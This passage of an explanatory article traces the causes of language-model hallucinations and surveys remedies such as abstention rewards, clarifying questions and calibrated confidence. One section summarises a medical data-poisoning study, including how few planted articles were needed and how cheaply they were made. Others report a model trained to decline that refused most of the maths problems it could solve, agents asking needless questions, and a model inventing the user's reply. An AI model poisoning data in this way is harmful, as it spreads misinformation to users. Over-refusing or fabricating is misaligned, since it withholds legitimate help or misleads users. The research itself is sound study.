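| Main remedy | Ask the user or fetch the document | Add the fact, look it up or decline | Correct or remove the false texts |

Kalai and colleagues proved that a model would make errors even after training on error-free data, meaning data that contain no false statements but may omit facts. Adding information to the prompt can help with errors from all three causes, so an improvement doesn't show which cause was responsible. For example, if a model stops crediting Edison after it receives a history of electric lighting, the error may have come from bad training texts or from a shortage of good ones.

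### Tracing false statements to training text

The most direct way to find the cause of an error is to search the training text. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) did this for errors from 14 models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo, which newer models have long since replaced. The errors came from about 150,000 responses to 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks.

For each task, a program split the responses into small claims and checked each one against a reference, such as the official index of Python packages. A response with eight claims, two of them unsupported, has a hallucination score of 25%. On the tasks that called for an answer, GPT-4's average score ranged from 3% for summaries to 86% for yes-or-no questions that also asked for a justification. The programs that used language models matched human labels in 83–92% of the cases the researchers sampled.

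The researchers then searched large collections of web text for some of the false claims and sorted them into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the text.
- **Type B:** a false fact was in the text, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** neither was there.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. A large training dataset may include news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that claim he was born in Kenya.

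Invented software packages were often Type B. Between 38% and 72% of the invented names appeared in the text, depending on the model. The samples were small. The 72% is 21 of 29 names from Llama-3-70B, and GPT-4's 52% is 13 of 25.

But the texts that contained these names weren't necessarily wrong. When the researchers read some of them, they found names of files in one programmer's own project, functions inside a larger package, and packages that had since been withdrawn. A programmer who has a file called my_class can correctly write a line of code that imports it. A model that copies this line into someone else's program makes an error, but removing only false statements from the training data would have left the line in. Type B therefore includes errors that come from correct text as well as errors inherited from bad data.

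Some of the names may not have been errors. The researchers' examples include rest_framework, which is the correct import name for the package indexed as djangorestframework. Churilov had to correct the same mistake. Of 121 Python names in the earlier list of names invented by all five models, 26 came only from correct import statements.

The study of US senators produced the opposite pattern. The researchers examined 500 cases in which models gave the wrong college for a senator, and for the Llama models the correct college was commonly in the text. These were Type A errors. The prompts may have contributed, because each asked about a senator who had represented a particular state and attended a particular college, and no such senator existed. A model that answered "yes" then had to name someone, and could do so by attaching the college in the question to a real senator, which more text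 about senators might not prevent.

Ravichander and colleagues also asked models about meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche and the engineer James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The models almost certainly made up these meetings, since they had so little text to copy from.

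In summaries, most false statements came from misreading the article in the prompt, not from missing or false training text. The researchers read 100 false statements from the better-performing models and found that 83 were misreadings. The other 17 introduced outside information, and OLMo wrote 11 of them. In a further 50 of OLMo's errors, 46% introduced outside information, often about dates. The researchers checked ten relevant training documents for each addition they could trace and found no support for any of the additions.

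In simplified versions of texts, 65.3% of the invented terms occurred somewhere in the training data. This is weak evidence that the errors were inherited, because almost any common word or name occurs somewhere in a large collection of web text, and a model could still use it in a claim that the training data doesn't contain.

Three of the nine tasks tested whether models would decline. One used the impossible meetings, another asked for scientific references that supported false claims, and the third asked for more items than existed, such as two continents with a "v" in their names. GPT-4 did best but still responded 29% of the time. It never accepted an impossible meeting, but it responded to 48% of the requests for references and 39% of the requests for too many items. Larger models generally hallucinated less on the tasks that called for an answer, but the researchers found no such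 trend on those that called for a refusal.

The tracing is seriously limited because, of the models whose errors the researchers traced, only OLMo had public training data. For the others, they searched public collections of web text instead, using C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for OpenAI's models. A claim missing from one of these collections may still have been in the model's real training data, so some Type C errors may belong to Type A or B. Finding a false claim in the text also doesn't prove that it caused the error. To show that, researchers would have to retrain the model without that text.

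### When the right information was available

Type A doesn't fit any of the three causes neatly. The prompt was complete, and the training text contained the correct fact and may have contained no false statement to remove. The summaries that misstate their articles don't fit neatly either, because the correct information was in the prompt.

A model can fail to learn a fact that is in its training text, so some Type A errors are coverage problems. If only a few of the documents give a senator's college, the model may not have seen the fact often enough to learn it. In other cases the model has learned the fact but doesn't produce it. Calderon and colleagues found this for a quarter to a third of the facts that the strongest models had stored.

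Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested in *HACK* whether these two situations differ inside a model. They treated a fact as known if a small open model consistently gave the right answer to a direct question, and as unknown if it consistently failed. They then found prompts with the same meaning as the direct question that made the model get known facts wrong. They adjusted the model's internal activations in a direction meant to make its answers more accurate, which should help only if the fact is already in the weights.

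The adjustment reduced errors on known facts by as much as 22% and errors on unknown facts by less than 8%. This is reasonable evidence that a model can fail to use knowledge it has, although most of the errors on known facts remained. More or cleaner training text on the subject may not fix those errors. The model needs a better way to recall what it has learned, such as time to reason before it answers.

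### False statements that training supplied

Inherited errors are easiest to recognise when people make the same mistake. TruthfulQA (2021) tested models on a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. According to the paper, this is expected if the falsehoods come from training, because a larger model imitates its training text more closely, including the false parts.

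These results are now old, and they couldn't show which texts had misled the models. Researchers can test this by planting falsehoods in the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation to The Pile, a public collection of text used for training. Replacing only 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors.

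According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the 0.001% was still a million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. A small share of a dataset can be a large share of its text on one subject. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives a cost of less than $100 for producing 50,000 articles, so 2,000 would have cost less than $4.

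TechSpot reports that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. That figure includes errors the models would have made anyway, so it overstates the effect of the planted articles. The models were small, with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters, and the effect could be larger or smaller in today's models.

Standard medical benchmarks didn't reveal the damage, because the poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones. Alber and colleagues flagged 91.9% of harmful content by comparing each answer with a database of established medical relationships. Their overall score for the method implies that about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

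TechSpot also reports that models trained with higher levels of misinformation produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the planted articles did not cover, so the models can't simply have copied these errors from the articles. Bad data can apparently also make a model more likely to invent things. If so, cleaning the data would prevent some fabrications as well as inherited errors.

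### What repeated sampling can reveal

Most people can't search a model's training data, but they can ask the model the same question several times. A birthday the model made up is likely to change from one answer to the next, while a popular misconception it learned from the data should stay the same.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The main difficulty is that a model can express the same answer in different words. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens, so an ordinary measure of variation would count them as a disagreement.

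Their method samples ten answers and sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each one implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised program decides. If p(C) is the share of the answers in group C, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(C) × log₂ p(C)

with the sum taken over all the groups. This is the version for models that don't reveal their probabilities. The other version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

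If all ten answers name Edison, they form one group and the entropy is zero. If ten guesses at a birthday are all different, the entropy is 3.3 bits, the highest possible with ten answers. Ten random dates are all different about 88% of the time. If five answers to the employee's question are 30 days, three are 90 and two are 60, the entropy is 1.49 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues give similar examples from Llama 2. When the model was asked three times what the protein STARD10 does, its answers gave three unrelated functions, all different from the one in its first answer. When it was asked which country has fado as its national music, every answer was Portugal. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year, it treated them as different and wrongly flagged the answer.

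Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. For a measure of variation in wording alone, the figure was 69%. The method also worked on longer texts. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers to those questions agreed with the claim.

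They apply the method only to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change for no relevant reason. They exclude consistent errors learned from bad data and systematic failures of reasoning, and argue that calling all of these hallucinations is unhelpful. Kim and colleagues use "confabulations" differently, for errors that persist however the question is worded.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy doesn't identify the cause of an error. The questions about the notice period and the birthday both produce varied answers, but the first needs a document and the second needs a fact. Hou and colleagues' clarification method could distinguish the two cases.

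### Fabrications that never change

Low semantic entropy is even harder to interpret, because models repeat some inventions as consistently as misconceptions learned from training data. Spracklen and colleagues found that 43% of the invented package names they retested appeared in all ten repetitions.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied this kind of error in general-knowledge and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy distinguished other errors from correct answers 82–92% of the time, but it distinguished self-consistent errors from correct answers only 36–54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some correct answers vary a little between samples, so an error that never varies can look more reliable than a correct answer.

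The classification depends on the sampling temperature, which Tan and colleagues set at 0.5. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a wrong answer and 0.2 to a single alternative. At a temperature of 1, the wrong answer would appear 15 times in a row in about 4% of tests. At 0.5, its probability would rise to 0.94, and the same streak would appear in about 40% of tests. Some errors that look consistent at a low temperature would therefore vary at a higher one.

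Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. This resembles the early TruthfulQA result. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions and biases from fine-tuning as possible causes, but they did not test either.

Another of their results makes widespread misconceptions a less likely explanation for most of these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. If both models had learned the falsehoods from popular web pages, we would expect more overlap. The difference is also useful in practice, because a classifier detected these errors better when it examined a second model's internal activations as well as the first model's.

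A model can even be consistently wrong on a question it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then placed each one after a short text, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the researchers' threshold for high certainty. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. The training data had supplied the right answers, so the model's confidence in the wrong ones wasn't a sign of bad data.

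When several models give the same false answer, a shared source becomes more plausible but not certain. Churilov gives two possible reasons why all five models invented the same 104 package names. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name that then ends up in every developer's training data, which would be close to an inherited error. Or the models may have learned the same naming convention and extended it in the same way, which would be a fabrication. More than half of the 104 names are within one character of a real package's name, which is compatible with both explanations.

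The test can also fail in the other direction, because inherited errors may vary. Suppose 70% of the training texts credit Edison with the light bulb and 30% credit the British inventor Joseph Swan, who also built on earlier work. A model that reproduced these proportions would name Edison ten times in a row in only about 3% of tests. Its mixed answers would look like guesses, although both names came directly from its training data. Varied answers are fairly good evidence that a model has no settled answer, but repeated answers are little evidence of where the answer came from.

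### Silence that becomes speech

Other kinds of AI system make similar errors, some of which have more than one possible cause. For example, some speech recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, sometimes add phrases such as "Thanks for watching" to their transcripts when nobody is speaking.

The simplest explanation is that the input is empty, as it was for the vision models that described missing X-rays. The recogniser has to produce text from a recording without words, and it writes what often comes at that point in a video. If its training included few silent recordings with blank transcripts, it would have had little chance to learn to output nothing.

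The phrase could also be inherited from bad training data. In the supplement to their paper, Alber and colleagues classify YouTube subtitles as vulnerable to misinformation because anyone can upload a video with subtitles that don't match it. A recogniser trained on silent clips with words in their subtitles has learned to write words during silence. Cutting out the silent parts before transcription would stop the phrase in either case, so to find the cause, a developer would have to retrain the recogniser without the mismatched subtitles.

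### Translations unrelated to the original

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, trained small German–English translation models and produced hallucinations both by altering the input and by adding bad training data.

For the first, they looked for sentences the models had memorised. They trained ten models on different random parts of the same 160,000 sentence pairs, and counted a pair as heavily memorised if models that had trained on it translated it much better than models that hadn't. They then put one common word at the start of each German sentence and checked whether the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one.

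Of the 100 most memorised sentences, 51 produced a hallucination with at least one of the 30 added words. In a random sample of 100 others, only one did. The gap shrank to eight versus four when the researchers measured memorisation by whether the model reproduced the whole translation exactly.

These errors didn't require false training data. The models had learned to translate an unusual sentence as a fixed whole, so they hadn't learned to translate a slightly different one. More examples of similar sentences might have helped, just as more examples of similar sums would help a model with an unfamiliar sum.

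In the second experiment, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 wrong pairs, in which the English had nothing to do with the German. These made up about 12% of the new training data. They arranged the pairs in four ways and tested each resulting model on 21 German sentences:

| Wrong pairs added to training | Result for the 21 test sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| Different German sentences, each with a different English one | 7 hallucinations, none copied from training |
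| Different German sentences, sharing 21 English ones | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from training |
| 21 German sentences, each with many different English ones | 16 repetitive, meaningless outputs |
| 21 German sentences, each always with the same wrong English one | All the wrong translations reproduced exactly |

Only the last row is an inherited error in the simple sense, because the model had trained on those German sentences with those false translations. In the third row, the model had never trained on the test sentences, but it translated them into English sentences that its training data had paired with other German text. For example, it translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as a statement about a football player's victory.

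The second row shows most clearly that bad data can lead to fabrication. The model hadn't trained on these German sentences, and none of its hallucinations matched an English sentence in the training data. The wrong pairs seem to have taught it that a translation doesn't have to follow the original. Removing those pairs would have prevented the hallucinations, but searching the training data for the hallucinated sentences would have found nothing.

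As with the poisoned medical models, the errors barely showed up in ordinary tests. On a standard test set, the noisy models scored at most 0.4 points below the clean one, which scored about 34. When the researchers used a noisy model's translations to train another system, suspected hallucinations in those data rose from 41 to as many as 688. A developer who trains one model on another's output can therefore multiply errors that the first developer never noticed.

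The effect in the second experiment was smaller from English to German, where the wrong pairs in the second and third rows caused only three and two hallucinations. The models were also very small by current standards. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) explains that researchers have often studied altered inputs because hallucinations are rare in translations of ordinary text.

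### Whether missing data is also bad data

One could object to distinguishing missing from false training data because both are defects in the data. If a developer could have prevented an invented birthday by adding a page with the date, the data were defective, just as they were when they contained the false credit to Edison. Huang and colleagues take this view in their survey and list both problems under data, while Lamba and colleagues put them under different headings.

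Incomplete training data cause many of these errors. Developers fix gaps by adding data but fix inherited errors by removing false data, so fixing one problem can make the other worse. For example, if a developer deletes an unreliable family-history website to remove its false claims, the model will inherit fewer errors but may lose the only page that gave a particular person's birthday. If users ask for that birthday, the model may now invent one.

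Some gaps in training data also can't be filled in advance. No collection of text can include next month's election result, and a model can't learn from other people's contracts which notice period applies to the person asking.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues criticise the usual classifications for a different reason. Most sort hallucinations by external properties, such as whether the answer was in the supplied text, but the right remedy may depend on what is happening inside the model. They propose sorting hallucinations by whether the model has the correct knowledge and how certain it is of its answer. This handles the Type A errors well, because it separates a model that has learned a senator's college from one that hasn't.

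Their scheme also has a gap. If a model lacks the right answer and confidently gives a wrong one, they call the error an "uninformed guess", whether the model memorised the falsehood or made it up. A developer who finds such an error would still have to search the training data to decide whether to remove a page or add one.

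## What reduces each kind of error

A developer should decide whether to add a page to the training data, remove one, or leave the data unchanged based on what the model lacked. A user can supply a missing detail, a search can supply a missing fact, and a program can apply a rule that the model applies unreliably. If none of these is possible, the model should decline to answer.

### Asking the user

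If the chatbot asks the employee what notice period her contract gives, her reply can raise the chance of a right answer from 50% to nearly 100%. But models often ask at the wrong times. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out what ambiguous expressions in a dialogue referred to. Without special training, it asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. A trained version asked in all of the ambiguous cases and none of the clear ones.

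Models also ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Telling such agents to ask more may therefore produce mostly useless questions.

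### How training can teach a model what to ask

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained small models to decide when to ask and what to ask. In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table in the prompt gives figures for 2018 and 2019. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeats the question, but if it asks which period the user means, it can find the right figure.

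The training signal has three parts. One rewards the final answer for matching the correct one. Another measures how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A fixed copy of the model computes both probabilities. Suppose it gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.8 with it. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the method multiplies this by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.42. If the user only repeats the question, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero.

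The third part teaches the model when to ask, using labels that mark which training questions are ambiguous. The model earns 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

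| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt the model to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Full training method | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the reward for helpful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward for asking at the right time | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

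The trained model still often asks for clarification when it doesn't need to. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so for every 100 questions, the model would ask for clarification about 14 times when it needed to and 22 times when it didn't. It asked much less often on two sets of ordinary trivia questions, for 5.6% and 9.4% of them.

Some attempts to ask for missing information failed because the model wrote a question and then made up the user's reply. This and other kinds of failure were about twice as common without the reward for asking at the right time. GPT-4o played the user in these experiments and knew exactly what the question meant, so real users may give less helpful replies.

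### What questions cost the user

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, estimated how much of a user's attention each question takes:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

A language model scores each question from 0 to 20 for how easy it is to read (r) and from 0 to 10 for how valuable the answer is likely to be (v). A clear question about which replacement a customer wants might score 18 for r and 9 for v, which gives a penalty of 1.2 units. An equally clear request to confirm the customer's only order might score 18 and 1, which gives a penalty of 2 units.

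In customer-service tasks, eight models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session when they had no limit. Limiting them to between one and three questions reduced the attention the questions required by 36–73%, and the models kept 86–94% of their task score. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also found that a moderate number of questions helped, raising agents' success rate from about 15% to over 21%, but that too many were counterproductive.

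A good question can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with requirements such as installation within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept an error in something the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant could correctly ask who will install the lock and still recommend an installer who can't come for a month.

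### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Missing details are harmful in programming because an agent can build a whole program on a wrong guess. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed details from descriptions of real software problems, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model to ask questions before the agent started work. Its questions raised the agent's success rate to 36.8%, the same as when GPT-5 asked the questions, but the small model asked 3.0 questions per task while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

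The training rewarded questions that would help the agent and that the user could answer. A user can usually say which web address appears in an error message, but probably can't describe the internal state of a program's cache.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 larger tasks based on freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client before writing the software, but not afterwards. The table shows the number of tasks for which the software passed every test.

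| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The improvement is large, but it probably overstates how often an unaided agent misunderstands what the client wants. The tests run each program with particular commands and expect particular outputs, so an agent that doesn't know these details can write useful software and still fail. The agents also had extra help, because a second model checked the client's replies before the agents received them.

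GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions. Across the nine models, the agents still answered the researchers' questions incorrectly for 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

Yang and colleagues found that putting every requirement in the prompt doesn't consistently help, since models miss more requirements when the list is long. They used a search program to choose which requirements to state, so that those the model already met by default could be left out. This improved accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by 41–45%. The method needs a test for every requirement, so it can't find one the developer never thought of.

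### Stating an assumption or answering each reading

Sometimes the model can help without asking for the missing detail by stating its assumption, as in "If your contract requires 30 days' notice and you resign today, you can leave in 30 days." The user can then check the notice period in the contract.

The model can also answer each reading of an ambiguous question separately. For the question about the operating loss, it could give the figures for both years and label them. This saves the user a reply and avoids the risk of choosing the wrong year. It becomes impractical when a question has many readings, such as "Who is the president of this country?" It also doesn't help when an agent has to choose one action, such as booking a table for two people or for six.

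### Looking up missing facts

For a rare or recent fact, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, the system can search for a page that gives it.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how retrieved documents affect answers to four sets of factual questions. With documents, Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers rose from 22.7% to 38.6% on average, and its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it declined to answer less often. Both are small models from 2024, but Llama's result fits Joren and colleagues' finding that documents can make a model less likely to abstain.

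Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. Retrieval therefore works best in a model that has also learned to decline to answer.

### Confidence targets

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

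p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is zero when p equals t, so the model gains by answering only when its confidence is above the target. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. The September 2025 text lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint, because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.

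With a penalty of 3, the model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays would lose about 2,990 points instead of gaining about three.

Some school exams already penalise wrong answers in this way. Stating the confidence target matters because the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add these targets to established tests, such as those for programming, because developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests.

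### Rewarding abstention during training

TruthRL uses a similar rule as a training reward:

- **+1** for a correct answer
- **0** for declining
- **−1** for a wrong answer

This corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. In the earlier example, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two admissions that it can't solve it. The average reward is now (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5. The two admissions score above the average, so training makes them more likely. With four right answers, two wrong ones and two admissions, the average would be 0.25, and training would make admissions less likely.

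Wei and colleagues compared this with a reward that scores declining to answer the same as a wrong answer. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results on the four sets of questions.

| Training | Without documents: correct / wrong / declined | With documents: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.1% / 53.1% / 14.8% | 37.7% / 54.1% / 8.2% |
| Declining counts as wrong | 36.7% / 63.3% / 0% | 52.2% / 47.7% / 0.1% |
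| Declining scores 0 | 31.0% / 20.5% / 48.5% | 44.4% / 18.8% / 36.8% |

When given documents, the model that could decline without a penalty gave about 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the one that couldn't, but also about 8 fewer correct ones. This is an improvement unless a correct answer does nearly four times as much good as a wrong one does harm. The model was trained on only one of the four question sets, so its tendency to decline extended to other factual questions.

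### When a model declines too much

A model can also learn to decline questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested an older approach, R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" for training questions it always gets wrong. When they gave the resulting model school maths problems, which were unlike its training questions, it declined 91.3% of them and answered 2.4% correctly. The original model had answered 83.0% correctly. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% of the problems and answered 84.6% correctly.

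The size of the reward for declining also matters. Wei and colleagues varied it while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1. These results are for one set of questions, with documents:

| Reward for declining | Answering pays if confidence is above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
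| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 1.1 correct ones. Raising it to +0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers but also 6.1 correct ones. The second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that states its confidence lets the user decide whether to rely on an answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

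reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% loses 0.27.

A model whose answer has a probability p of being right does best by stating p as its confidence, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other ways of scoring confidence don't always reward that choice. With a logarithmic penalty, stating 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which would earn 0.

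Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model had to recognise when its documents were incomplete. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
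|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training the model to state calibrated confidence lowered its accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. Its calibration error was 0.03, but calibration error doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have an error of zero, and its confidence would be useless for choosing between answers. The trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

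The model still answered every question, and about 38% of its HotpotQA answers were wrong. The model's stated confidence reduces harm only if the user takes it into account or the system withholds the least certain answers, as Joren and colleagues' selective-answering method does.

### Running code and checking proofs

When an answer follows from rules, the model can use a program to compute it. For example, a model that miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK can write and run a line of code that counts them. This can work even though the word may be unfamiliar, because code for counting letters is common in training data. Similarly, a model can use a calculator to add a pair of six-digit numbers it has never seen together.

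The model still has to set up the problem correctly. If it assumes that no snowballs melt, the computer will calculate 60 ÷ 20 and return three hours. Similarly, a proof checker won't catch a formal statement that misstates the problem.

Tests can find mistakes in longer programs, but only those the tests cover. In *SWE-Clar*, agents that had the complete requirements and could run their own checks before submitting still failed 25–29% of the tasks. Hidden tests caught these failures, so a client with similar tests could have rejected the software before using it.

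### Using a remedy on the wrong cause

In the same experiment, the agents that couldn't question the client passed only 5–6% of the tasks, even though they could still run and test their code. Testing didn't match the cause of the errors, because an agent can find crashes by running a program but can't learn what the client wanted that way.

Cleaner training data would not help the employee either, because it still would not include her contract. A web search could make the chatbot's answer worse. It might return accurate pages that give one month as a common notice period, and the chatbot could then cite them as support for a wrong figure.

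A clarifying question can't correct a learned misconception. If a user asks who invented the light bulb, the model could ask whether they mean the first electric light or the first practical bulb. But if every relevant text in its training data credits Edison with both, the model will name Edison whichever the user chooses. Abstention training may not help, because the model will probably assign high confidence to an answer that its training data repeated many times. If the training answer key also lists "Edison", a reward for correctness or confidence will strengthen the error.

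Correcting the false texts or showing the model a reliable history can fix this mistake. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training already reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can correct these in advance because many people repeat them.
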